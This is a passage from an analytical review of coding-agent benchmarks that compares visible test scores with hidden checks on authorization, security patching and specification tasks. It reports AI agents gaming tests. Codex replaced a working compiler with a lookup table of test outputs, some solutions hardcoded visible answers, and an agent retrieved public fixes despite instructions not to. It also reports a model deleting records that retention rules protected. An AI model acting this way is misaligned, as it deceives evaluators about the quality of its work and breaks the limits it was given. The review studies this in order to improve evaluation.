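This environment also shows that the calibration establishes little about individual rules. If the line about deletion were faulty and could never fail, the bad candidate would still fail the second check because of the billing code, the good candidate would still pass, and the calibration would look perfect. The first and last checks also overlap heavily, since both depend mostly on which error the programmer chose for another tenant's project, so passing two of the three checks doesn't necessarily mean getting two separate rules right.

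A valid patch could fail too. The message "No such project" would hide another company's project just as well as "Not found", but a check that looks for the exact words would reject it.

### Eight runs and one missing rule

Veit ran Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 four times each on this task. All eight patches passed the visible tests and both hidden checks on other tenants' projects. But they all failed the hidden check on roles, because they left out field-level restrictions entirely and any user could still edit any field.

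Each model passed 8 of its 12 hidden checks. Reporting the results this way makes them sound much better and helps locate where a patch went wrong, but a firm that merged any of the eight patches would have had the same gap in its billing controls.

Veit's claim that both models reproduced the pattern of the bad candidate is only partly right, because their patches returned "Not found" and the bad candidate returned "Forbidden". The models' patches were better than the bad candidate, which he had written to represent a competent programmer's mistake. This difference doesn't weaken the result, because the checks test what the program does, not how closely it resembles the bad candidate. But it shows how hard it is to predict which mistakes a model will make.

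### The junior developer

Veit also asked one junior developer to do three of the tasks. The developer knew JavaScript moderately well, had some security experience and had not seen the tasks before. The developer spent 25 minutes on the authorization task, 8 on a task about secure connections and 22 on a task about rate limiting, and passed all the visible tests and 8 of the 9 hidden checks.

The one failure was on the role check, which both models had also failed, but for a different reason. The developer had restricted which fields each role could edit, but when a user tried to change a forbidden field, the program ignored the change without throwing an error. The developer explained, "I simply didn't edit the value". The hidden check passes only if the program throws an error.

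Suppose a user with the developer role tries to change a project's billing code. The three patches behave as follows:

| Patch | Billing code afterwards | Response to the user | Role check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 | Changed | No error | Fail |
| Junior developer | Unchanged | No error | Fail |
| Good candidate | Unchanged | Error | Pass |

The models omitted the rule, leaving the billing codes unprotected. The junior developer implemented it differently from the way Veit had in mind. That version protects the billing code, but a user who sees no error may believe that the change went through.

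Both kinds of patch fail the hidden check, so an evaluator can't tell from the result alone which kind of failure occurred. Checking the stored billing code after the attempted change would distinguish them, because the junior developer's patch would pass and the models' patches would fail. The evaluator could then test for the error separately, if the documents give fair notice that the program must throw one.

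A patch that omits a requirement can't show whether the model noticed it, because a model may notice a rule and still not implement it. In Veit's own task on deleting user data, Sonnet 4 cited the retention rules and then deleted the records anyway. "Omission" is therefore a fair description of the finished patches, but they can't establish Veit's conclusion that the models did not recognise the requirement at all.

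The junior developer who served as the human baseline passed eight of the nine hidden checks across the three tasks, which was better than Sonnet 4 but no better than Opus 4. The developer didn't get a full pass on the authorization task, and neither did the models. Opus 4 passed two of that task's three hidden checks every time and got a full pass in every valid run of the other two tasks, so its usual score was also eight out of nine.

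The baseline shows that a person with modest experience can solve two of the tasks in half an hour, so the documents for those tasks contain enough information. It doesn't show this for the authorization task, where the only full pass belongs to the good candidate that comes with the environment. The junior developer said the hardest part was knowing which document to follow exactly, and pointed to a contradiction between the authorization design and the data classification.

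### More than one wrong patch

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a test suite's strength as the range of plausible wrong behaviour it can reject. A single bad candidate is a small sample of that range, and other benchmark designers use more than one.

Che and colleagues require each of their game tasks to pass two further trials. First, a second correct solution, written differently but with the same observable behaviour, must pass. Second, for each capability the task is meant to test, the designers make a mutant, a version of the program with only that capability removed. The mutant must fail at least one scenario designed to expose the loss. For the authorization task, one mutant might let developers delete projects but get everything else right. Another might stop developers, but not project managers, from editing the billing code. If the check's deletion line could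 never fail, the first mutant would reveal this, but Veit's bad candidate would not.

To test whether validation with mutants is worthwhile, Che and colleagues went back to the grading criteria for 36 of their tasks as they stood before that validation. These criteria passed 127 of 666 mutants (19%), which exposed 24 missing checks across 19 tasks, more than half of the 36. Testing the criteria with correct solutions alone had not revealed these gaps.

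However, closing the gaps changed only three results for real submissions from pass to fail. The agents had apparently made few of the mistakes that the missing checks would have caught. Weak calibration may therefore do little harm to someone who only wants to rank models. It matters more to a firm that uses the same checks to decide whether to merge a patch, because merging a single faulty patch can be expensive.

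If the same person writes the mutants and the checks, both will reflect the mistakes that person happened to imagine. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem by hiding the mutants from the test author. If a mutant passes the checks, the test author learns which requirement it violated, what triggers the fault and what the program does wrong, but never sees the code. Each mutant must also fail a check tied to the requirement it breaks, so rejecting it for an unrelated reason doesn't count as a success.

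The same method adds a patch from a solver who worked without seeing the tests. The patch is labeled correct or incorrect, and the test result has to match the label. This is a good way to find out whether the tests depend on one person's idea of the solution.

Veit's junior developer was, in effect, this kind of solver. If Veit had used the patch to calibrate the role check, he would have had to decide whether silently ignoring a forbidden edit was acceptable. If it was, he should have loosened the check. If it wasn't, he could have made sure this was clear in the documents. Instead, the disagreement appeared in his results as a human failure.

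None of this proves that the checks are complete. *GameEngineBench* also uses mutants, and it warns that catching them doesn't establish that the tests would catch every wrong implementation. Still, ten mutants aimed at ten separate rules are much better evidence than one bad candidate that breaks several rules at once.

### How much eight runs can show

The hidden checks always give the same verdict on the same patch, but a model may write a different patch on each run. Veit used the default temperature of 1.0, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the output. He ran Sonnet 4 two to four times on each task and Opus 4 three or four times, and excluded replies that his program could not read. How much can so few runs reveal about a model's long-run success rate?

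A common way to answer it is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a small number of successes and failures. With no successes in n runs, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to

z² / (n + z²),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, so z² is about 3.84. For no full passes in four runs, this gives 3.84 / 7.84, or 0.49. For none in eight it gives 3.84 / 11.84, or 0.32.

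Veit mistakenly gives 0.71 as the Wilson upper bound for no full passes in four runs. That figure matches the upper bound of another standard method, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, for none in three. The correct bound is lower, so the data support a stronger claim than he makes. Even so, based on its four runs alone, either model could have a true full-pass rate of nearly one half on this task. The tighter bound of 0.32 pools the eight runs, so it holds only if Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 have about the same success rate.

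Three full passes in three runs are also compatible with a true pass rate as low as 0.44, so a task that a model passed every time may be no easier for it than one it passed once in three attempts. Veit acknowledges this when he calls his difficulty tiers rough categories.

Larger studies also find that results change a lot from one attempt to the next. Che and colleagues gave Qwen 3.8 Max three attempts at each of their 72 tasks. It solved 62.5% of them at least once but only 27.8% all three times, so on roughly a third of the tasks it passed some attempts and failed others.

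More runs would narrow the interval for the authorization task, but estimating how often models neglect role restrictions in general would require many tasks with different code, documents and wording. Veit tested only one wording of each task's prompt.

### One reply, two old models

Each model in Veit's study received the code, the documents and the visible tests in a prompt and returned a single structured list of edits, with a limit of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It couldn't open other files, run the tests or revise its patch. Veit calls the study a test of coding agents, but these limits mean the models did not work as agents in the usual sense.

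It is hard to say which way this affects the results. A real agent could test its patch as each kind of user and reread the design document before finishing, but it would have to find the documents itself, whereas Veit gave them to the models. Running the visible tests would not have helped on the authorization task, since all eight patches already passed them and an agent could not have learned about billing codes from them.

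In Che and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3.8 Max solved 26% of the tasks in one agent program and 44% in another. Veit's failure rates therefore may not carry over to Claude Code or Codex, even with the same models.

The age of the models is another problem. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists June 15, 2026 as the retirement date for both Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, about two months after the study appeared. Neither Veit nor anyone else seems to have published a rerun on newer models. Ashiba Research lists a different programme, on the low-level code that runs on AI chips, as its current public focus. Newer models may well add the missing role restrictions, but that is a guess until somebody runs the task again.

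## Measuring the gap between visible and hidden results

Researchers use at least four metrics to summarize how a batch of patches performs on the visible tests and the hidden checks. Depending on the metric, the same data can make an agent look careless or fairly reliable.

Suppose an agent submits one patch for each of 100 tasks, and each task has three hidden checks. Ninety patches pass every visible test. Of these, 36 pass all three hidden checks and 54 fail exactly one. The other 10 patches fail every visible test and every hidden check.

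| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-fail rate | 54 ÷ 90 | 60% | If the visible tests pass, how likely is the patch to break a checked rule? |
| Full-pass rate | 36 ÷ 100 | 36% | How often does the agent deliver a patch that passes everything? |
| Check-level pass rate among visible passers | 216 ÷ 270 | 80% | What share of the hidden checks do these patches pass? |
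| Difference in mean pass rates | 90% − 72% | 18 points | How far does the visible score exceed the hidden one? |

The check-level rate counts checks instead of patches. The 54 patches pass two checks each and the 36 pass three each, so the 90 patches together pass 216 of 270 checks. The last measure includes the 10 useless patches, so the agent passes 216 of 300 hidden checks, or 72%.

Someone deciding whether to use the agent will care more about the full-pass rate than the hidden-fail rate, because the full-pass rate also accounts for tasks on which the agent made no progress. The check-level rate is most useful when the evaluator breaks it down by rule to see which ones the agent misses. The difference in mean pass rates is the easiest to calculate, because it requires only two averages, not per-patch results.

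The two measures that count checks can come out the same whether many patches fail one check each or a few patches fail all of them. Suppose the same 54 failures all came from 18 patches that failed all three checks. The check-level rate would still be 80% and the difference still 18 points, but the hidden-fail rate would drop from 60% to 20% and the full-pass rate would double to 72%. In Veit's authorization task, both models passed two thirds of the hidden checks but never got a full pass.

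The hidden-fail rate depends on how many checks the evaluator writes. If each check independently catches 20% of the patches that pass the visible tests, three checks catch about 49% of them and ten catch about 89%, even though the patches are no worse. Hidden-fail rates from studies with different numbers of checks are therefore not comparable, even if the studies are sound.

The difference in mean pass rates can also shrink when the agent gets worse. If the agent submitted another 100 patches that failed every test, its visible score would fall to 45% and its hidden score to 36%, reducing the difference from 18 points to 9.

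### Five solutions to each of 49 problems

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measured a hidden-fail rate for short Python functions and called it the Intent Violation Rate. They took 49 problems from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and wrote a complete description of each. Then they removed some requirements and gave the model the rest of the description. One stated test covers the remaining description, and up to three hidden tests cover the removed requirements.

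Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions to every problem. For each problem, Haing and colleagues took the solutions that passed the stated test and calculated the share that failed at least one hidden test. The Intent Violation Rate is the average of these shares across the problems. It was 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (95% confidence interval 40.4% to 68.1%) and 63.5% for GPT-4.1 (50.0% to 76.5%). The intervals overlap a lot, and the researchers don't claim that either model is better.

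Their published counts are detailed enough to work out the other measures too:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent Violation Rate (average over problems) | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| Hidden-fail rate (all solutions pooled) | 55% | 63% |
| Full-pass rate | 42% | 34% |
| Check-level pass rate among visible passers | 66% | 63% |
| Difference in mean pass rates | 25 to 33 points | 26 to 36 points |

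The last row gives ranges because the paper reports hidden results only for solutions that passed the stated test. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 of the 245 solutions did not pass it, so the difference depends on what their hidden results would have been.

The rate on individual problems was rarely near the average. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was exactly 0 or 1 on 45 of the 47 problems with at least one solution that passed the visible tests, and for GPT-4.1 on 42 of 46. A model that broke a hidden rule once nearly always broke it in all its other solutions to that problem.

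This clustering is why the confidence intervals are so wide. If the 231 passing solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 points. But five near-identical answers to one problem are worth little more than one answer, so the real margin is about 14 points, roughly what 47 independent solutions would give. Anyone repeating the study should add problems, not runs. (The opposite may hold for larger tasks, such as those of Che and colleagues, where the same model often passed on one attempt and failed on the next.)

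Haing and colleagues conclude that the violations are systematic, not random. They are right, but a model will also fail systematically if it has no way to discover the rule.

### The string with no letters

In HumanEval/161, one of the 49 problems, the models were told to swap the case of each letter, "leaving non-letter characters unchanged". A hidden rule required a string with no letters to be reversed, and the hidden test checks that `'1234'` becomes `'4321'`.

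All ten solutions, five from each model, failed this test. The hidden rule contradicts the task text, which requires `'1234'` to stay as it is, so even a model that guessed the rule would have had to disobey the instructions to pass.

Haing and colleagues checked their tests by running a reference solution to every problem. They repaired the tests this exposed as faulty and confirmed that the final reference solutions passed every test. They conclude that the hidden tests are not the source of the violations. But the reference solution for HumanEval/161 contains the reversal rule, so running it shows that a program can pass the hidden test, as Veit's good candidates do, but not that a programmer could write that program from the text the models saw.

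Two more of the problems printed in the paper have a similar fault. In HumanEval/88, the task is to return a sorted copy of a list, but the hidden rule reverses the order if the first and last numbers have an even sum, which no convention would suggest. In HumanEval/34, the task is to return the unique elements of a list, and the hidden test requires ascending order, although keeping the original order would be just as sensible. Again, every solution from either model that passed the visible tests failed the hidden ones.

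A pass can be equally misleading. The task in HumanEval/25 is to find the prime factors of a number, and a hidden rule requires them to be in ascending order. All ten solutions obeyed the rule, but the usual way of finding prime factors produces them in that order anyway, so the models may never have considered it.

The Intent Violation Rate therefore does not measure how often agents make mistakes. Removing the three faulty problems would lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate only to about 51%, but it also failed every time on 22 other problems, and nobody has published which of those rules it could have discovered. The figure is better evidence that developers who leave requirements like these out of their prompts will often get code that breaks them. Haing and colleagues recommend using the rate as a relative diagnostic, not as an absolute measure of correctness.

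It's also unclear whether the models saw the stated test. According to the main text they did, but the prompt template in the appendix contains only the task description and some formatting rules. Either way, the models wrote single functions in a single reply, which is much further from an agent's normal work than even Veit's tasks.

### Features that have to work together

*SpecBench*, released in May 2026, avoids most of these problems by giving the agent a full specification. In each of its 30 tasks, the agent has to write a complete program, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might use all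 three in one query.

The benchmark measures the gap for each program as

Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test is the share of hidden tests. This is the difference in mean pass rates from the worked example, applied to one program at a time.

Most agents came close to a perfect visible score, whatever their hidden score. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger for larger programs. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The gap never exceeded 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

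The trend has an R² of 0.21, so code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the gap, which is too little for a team to predict the gap on its own project. Size may also be a proxy for difficulty, since the largest tasks are kernels, compilers and a JavaScript engine, which would be difficult at any length.

The worst failure was on the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the correct outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its compiler simply looked up each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

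Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept whichever candidate had the best visible score, so it discarded the compiler in favour of the table. The gap was 10 points for the compiler and 97 for the table, which ranks the two programs correctly. But other compilers in the study had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all.

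### Gaming or difficulty?

*SpecBench* treats any positive gap as reward hacking. It argues that the hidden tests check only what the specification requires, so a program that meets the specification will pass both sets of tests and have no gap. A positive gap therefore means that the program doesn't meet the specification, but not necessarily that the agent gamed the tests. An agent that wasn't trying to game them can also write bugs, and those bugs may be easier to trigger when several features are used at once.

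A program can do worse on hidden tests than on visible ones even if the agent did not game the visible tests. Suppose each visible test checks one feature, each hidden test needs five features to work together, and each feature works in 95% of the situations that the tests create. If the faults are independent, the program passes 95% of the visible tests but only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the hidden ones, a gap of about 18 points. Larger programs usually have more features to combine, so if this explanation is right, the gap should grow with code size.

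The benchmark's own results mostly favour this explanation. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. The most common fault was that agents had written each feature as a separate piece that couldn't share information with the others. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't find columns from a joined table. The researchers say this was not deliberate reward hacking. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if combining features takes skill.

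The researchers tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test rewarded them, this should have closed the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. The researchers conclude that some combinations are hard to get right, which is difficult to reconcile with their definition of the gap.

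Another experiment used a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of the benchmark's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Gaming the visible tests can't explain this gap, because the compiler's developers had never used them and had tested it against a large public collection of C programs instead.

The compiler passed over 97% of the combined tests that used valid programs, so difficulty with combinations doesn't explain this gap either. Nearly all its failures came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The public collection contained only valid programs, so nobody had noticed that the compiler accepted invalid ones. This is the same kind of failure as the deleted invoices. *SpecBench* counts it as reward hacking, but that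 use of the term is too broad, because it would cover any failure that the tests missed.

A cleaner way to test the connection is to hide tests of the same kind as the visible ones. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) did this in *EvilGenie* with hard programming puzzles, holding back a random 30% of each puzzle's test cases, up to ten. They gave the puzzles to Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI and used both language models and human reviewers to look for cheating.

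On the 145 puzzles with sound tests, the three agents produced 435 solutions. Only nine passed all the visible tests and failed a hidden one:

- Four were honest attempts that missed an edge case or ran too slowly.
- Three used a rule of thumb that worked on many inputs but didn't solve the puzzle in general.
- Two had the answers to visible tests written into the code.

Another three rule-of-thumb solutions passed every hidden test. So a hidden failure doesn't prove that an agent gamed the tests, and an agent that passes them all may still have taken a shortcut. Nine cases are too few to estimate how often each happens, and the agents date from 2025. But Gabor and colleagues found that a language model reading the code was much better than hidden tests at identifying the cheats. Evaluators can use the gap to choose which programs to read, but they still need to read the code to judge whether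 an agent cheated.

### Patches that stop the crash

A security bug report often includes an input that crashes the program. Many benchmarks accept a patch if that input no longer crashes it, but a patch can prevent the crash without fixing the underlying bug.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, Northwestern University, 2026) studied the problem using 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects. For each bug, the hidden checks were the tests that the project's maintainers had added with their own fix.

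One bug concerned `range()`, a PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP wrongly treated its arguments as text. The maintainers corrected the condition that decides whether the arguments are text. A more defensive patch could add a check where the crash happens and throw an error unless both arguments are text. This would also stop the crash and pass all the existing tests, but it would break `range(9.9, '0')`, which the maintainers' new test checks and which PHP should accept by converting `'0'` to a number.

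The researchers ran three Claude models on all 112 bugs:

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the maintainers' tests | Difference | Share of crash-stopping patches that fail the maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 33.9 points | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 36.6 points | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 29.5 points | 32.7% |

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, which brought the study to a wider audience, gives the bottom-right figure as a "third of the patches". Between the two Sonnet models, the difference in points grew while the share in the last column fell slightly, but both changes are small enough to be chance.

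The last column is not strictly a hidden-fail rate, because the crash test was also hidden. The agents in this comparison received a description of the bug but not the crashing input. The visible tests were the project's existing ones, which about 95% of the patches from the two newer models passed.

In another experiment, the researchers did show Claude Sonnet 4.0 the crashing input. They used the 62 bugs in Go projects, where the input is a short, readable program.

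| | Crashing input withheld | Crashing input shown |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the crash | 69% | 95% |
| Passes the maintainers' tests | 42% | 48% |
| Share of crash-stopping patches that fail the maintainers' tests | about 40% | about 49% |

(The last row assumes that every patch passing the maintainers' tests also stopped the crash. That held for all but one of the 734 results in the study.)

When the agent could see the input, it produced 16 more patches that stopped the crash, but only four more that passed the maintainers' tests. The share of crash-stopping patches that failed those tests rose from 40% to 49%. With 62 bugs and one run on each, that rise may be due to chance, but it is what one would expect from an agent that can revise its patch until a visible test passes.

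Some of the failures may come from the grading rather than the patches. Le and colleagues admit that maintainers' tests can be too narrow, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. They also describe an agent that fixed a bug correctly and then updated a test file to match. The maintainers' tests changed the same file, so the two sets of changes conflicted and the grader recorded a failure. The researchers now restore the original test files before grading, but they report that such conflicts could affect as many as 32% of cases in a single run. Any benchmark that doesn't handle them will report a gap caused partly by its own grading program.

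### The weakest agent with the best rate

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland ran a larger study, *PatchBench*, which tested 11 agents on 213 security flaws in C and C++ programs. They gave every agent the crashing input for each flaw. The hidden checks include other inputs that trigger the same flaw, the project's own unit tests, and harmless inputs on which the patched program must behave like a reference version. A patch solves the task only if it passes every check.

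On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but solved 45.3% of them. Even the three best agents, which stopped more than 97% of the crashes, solved only 57% to 59% of the tasks. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary flaws, because the researchers chose cases where the right fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. Agents often add a quick safeguard where the program crashed, which is rarely enough in these cases.

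The hidden checks seem fair. The researchers examined all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and found that none had repaired the flaw. If anything, the checks are slightly too lenient, since about 7% of the Codex patches that passed everything still left part of the cause in place.

The choice of measure changes which agent looks best. In this selection of four agents, the hidden-fail rate comes from dividing the unsolved crash-stopping patches by all crash-stopping patches:

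| Agent | Stops the crash | Solves the task | Hidden-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 39% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 56% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 43% |
| RoboDuck with GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% | 36% |

OpenHands with GPT-5 has the highest hidden-fail rate of the 11 agents and solves slightly fewer tasks than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Yet it has far fewer crashes than the Gemini agent and almost as few as Codex.

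RoboDuck, built for a competition in automated security repair, solves the fewest tasks of the 11 but has the lowest hidden-fail rate. One reason may be that it ends runs more readily. Shen and colleagues report that it stops when it fails to apply a patch and lets the model end a run when the model's confidence is too low.

Over the 213 tasks, RoboDuck produced 63 patches that passed everything and 36 that only stopped the crash, while Codex produced 126 and 81, respectively. A firm that reviews every patch closely would probably prefer Codex, since it produces twice as many good fixes. If the firm instead merged every patch that stopped the crash, it would get fewer false fixes from RoboDuck but leave more than half of the crashes unrepaired.

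## Access control and data retention rules

Access control rules limit who may read or change something, and retention rules limit what a program may delete and when. Both forbid actions. Most tests check that a program does something it should do, so a program that ignores every prohibition can still pass them.

Suppose the subscription firm lets customers view their invoices online. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, discuss an endpoint (an address at which a web application accepts requests) much like this one:

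```
@get("/invoices/<id>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(id):
    return invoices.find(id)
```

A developer would naturally test that Alice can read her own invoice:

```
log_in(alice)
expect( get("/invoices/17") == alices_invoice )
```

The test passes. But `login_required` only confirms that the user has logged in, so Bob can read Alice's invoice by typing her invoice number into the address. This second test would expose the problem:

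```
log_in(bob)
expect( get("/invoices/17") == "Not found" )
```

A useful set of tests checks both what a program must do and what it must not do. A program that permits every request will pass if the tests make only permitted requests, and one that refuses every request will pass if they make only prohibited ones. Similarly, a function that deletes everything about a customer passes every test that only checks whether the customer's data has gone, which is how the invoices disappeared earlier.

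Automated scanners don't fill this gap. They are good at finding code that passes a user's text straight into a database command, because that is a mistake in any application. The invoice endpoint is a mistake only because invoices belong to individual customers, and the same code would be correct for documents that all users share. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published access control flaws, and two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of them. A language model agent that simply looked through the code found three. When a program made agents work through the application one endpoint at a time, they found 19, although a second model confirmed only about half of everything they reported.

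Duarte and colleagues report that in November 2025, such a flaw in OpenReview, a platform for reviewing academic papers, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 conference submissions. Some reviewers then received threats and offers of bribes.

### Features that people once got wrong

The best-known benchmark for this kind of failure is SusVibes, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues built from real security mistakes (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2025). It has 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. For each task, they found a change that had fixed a security flaw, went back to the version before the fix and removed the whole feature that contained the flaw. The agent has to write the feature again from a description.

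The description leaves out security on purpose. The hidden security tests come from those the project's developers added when they fixed the flaw. The average task has about 69 functional tests and four security tests.

The researchers calibrated both sets of tests on three versions of each project, as Veit did. They improved on Veit's method by using the original flawed feature as the bad candidate. Real developers wrote and published that feature, so nobody had to guess what a plausible mistake would look like.

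SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, passed the functional tests on 61% of the tasks when it used Claude Sonnet 4, but it passed both the functional and security tests on only 10.5%. About 83% of its working solutions therefore failed the security tests. The most secure of the nine combinations of agent program and model, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, passed both sets of tests on 12.5% of the tasks.

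That 83% resembles a hidden-fail rate but may not strictly be one, because it is unclear whether the agent could see the tests. The instructions for writing the task descriptions state that the reader cannot see the tests, but a later account of the benchmark describes the functional tests as available to the agent.

The 2026 conference version of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* gives 57% and 11.8% for the same agent and model. A difference of a few points is normal for this benchmark, since *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports 55% and 7.5% from a repeat of the original experiment.

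The rates cover 77 types of weakness, so they don't show how well agents handle access control. In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. Its version worked, but it returned early if a user had no usable password. An attacker could use the difference in response time to work out which usernames exist. In another task, the agent let editors add links to web pages without blocking links that run code in the visitor's browser. An ordinary user would never notice whether the program obeyed these security rules, and the same is true of access control rules.

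### Why hints didn't help

The agents in SusVibes had already been reminded to follow good security practice. Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger hints with SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment, the agent chose the likely weaknesses from a list before it started. In the other, the researchers told it which type of weakness the hidden tests checked for.

| Hint | Passes functional tests | Also passes security tests |
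|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 61.0% | 10.5% |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| Agent is told the weakness | 56.0% | 10.5% |

The hints made some insecure solutions secure. But the agent also broke features that had worked before, including some that had been secure, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The researchers suggest that the agent shifted its attention from the feature itself to security. In one task, it succeeded in 81 steps with the general reminder but failed with the stronger instructions, when it used some of its steps for security testing.

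When the agent picked the weaknesses itself, it chose between seven and eight per task on average and still often missed the right one. According to the conference slides of Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), the hints raised the security score by about 3 points and lowered the function score by up to 7. These results are slightly more encouraging, but most of the gap remains.

The name of a weakness is also a fairly poor hint. A developer told to watch out for "missing authorization" still doesn't know which of 200 endpoints needs a check or who should pass it. These hints failed with this model in the experiment, but more specific instructions might work.

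### Newer agents on the same tasks

Newer agents do much better than SWE-agent did with Claude Sonnet 4. Endor Labs runs a public leaderboard based on SusVibes. It sells software security tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code is unsafe. The most recent scores in this table come from *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, September 2026). The last column shows the share of working solutions that are insecure.

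| Agent and model | Passes functional tests | Also passes security tests | Share of working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |

More than half of the working solutions from the best agents still fail the security tests. In April 2026, Compagna wrote that agents were getting much better at writing code that works but not at writing code that is safe. That no longer holds, because the best secure score on the leaderboard has more than doubled from 17.3% since then.

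SusVibes scores depend a lot on how strictly the evaluator checks for copied answers. The benchmark uses public bug fixes, and the fix is often still in the project's version history. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the fix in 163 of the 200 tasks, despite instructions not to. Newer agents do this less, but they may remember the fix from their training data. An audit in *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) confirmed 182 cases of copying across the leaderboard, 137 of them from memory. Some patches reproduced long comments from the original fix word for word.

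The same audit found scoring errors, such as a patch counted as secure despite failing the one security test that mattered. After the corrections, the secure score of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. Compagna reports that reviewers cleared all 16 suspicious cases for GPT-6 Astra. But reviewers would find it hard to spot a memorized fix that a model had reworded, so even the audited scores may be somewhat too high. The agents may do worse on a firm's private code, where no public fix exists.

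### Closing a hole that somebody has found

*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies access control by itself. Its benchmark, BAC-Bench, has 46 real vulnerabilities from six open-source web applications, including the medical records system OpenEMR and the file-storage service Nextcloud. (Duarte and colleagues use the same name for a different benchmark of their own.) The agent has a much easier starting point here because it receives a description of the vulnerability and of the steps an attacker would take. It doesn't have to notice that a rule is missing before enforcing it.

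The researchers define the problem precisely. For every request q, let P(q) be the decision that the application's policy calls for and C(q) the decision that its code makes. Each is either "allow" or "deny". The code can then go wrong in two ways:

- P(q) = deny but C(q) = allow, as when Bob reads Alice's invoice.
- P(q) = allow but C(q) = deny, as when Alice can't read her own.

A successful patch must deny every request that exploits the reported vulnerability, and it must not start denying legitimate requests. (The formula in the paper for the second condition leaves out the word "legitimate". Taken literally, it would require the patch to keep allowing the attack, so no patch could meet both conditions.)

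Two hidden programs, an exploit test and a functional test, check these conditions. The exploit test carries out the attack. If the attack reads data, the test puts a unique string into the victim's records and then looks for it in the response the attacker receives. If the attack changes data, the test checks the database afterwards, because an application may silently accept a forbidden change, or silently refuse one, as the junior developer's patch did. The functional test confirms that a user with the right permissions can still perform the actions the patch should not affect.

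Security experts wrote both programs for each vulnerability with help from language models. They confirmed that the attack worked on the unpatched application and that the functional test passed on it.

Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 repaired 79.0% of the vulnerabilities on average over three runs, and Codex with GPT-5.5 repaired 76.8%. The runs varied quite a lot, with Claude Code's ranging from 71.7% to 84.8%.

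The researchers also tested eight language models without a full agent program. At first, each model saw only the files that the official fix had changed and had to reply with a complete patch.

| What the model could do | Patches in a usable format | Vulnerabilities repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Reply once | 62.5% | 37.7% |
| Correct formatting errors | 96.1% | 51.2% |
| Correct formatting errors and open other files | 93.4% | 66.0% |

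Many of the early failures came from badly formatted patches rather than access control errors. More than a third of the patches had mistakes such as wrong line counts, so the standard tool for applying patches rejected them. Claude Opus 4.8 made such mistakes especially often, and only 42% of its patches were usable, which is why it repaired just 30% of the vulnerabilities in a single reply but 75% once it could correct its format and read more files.

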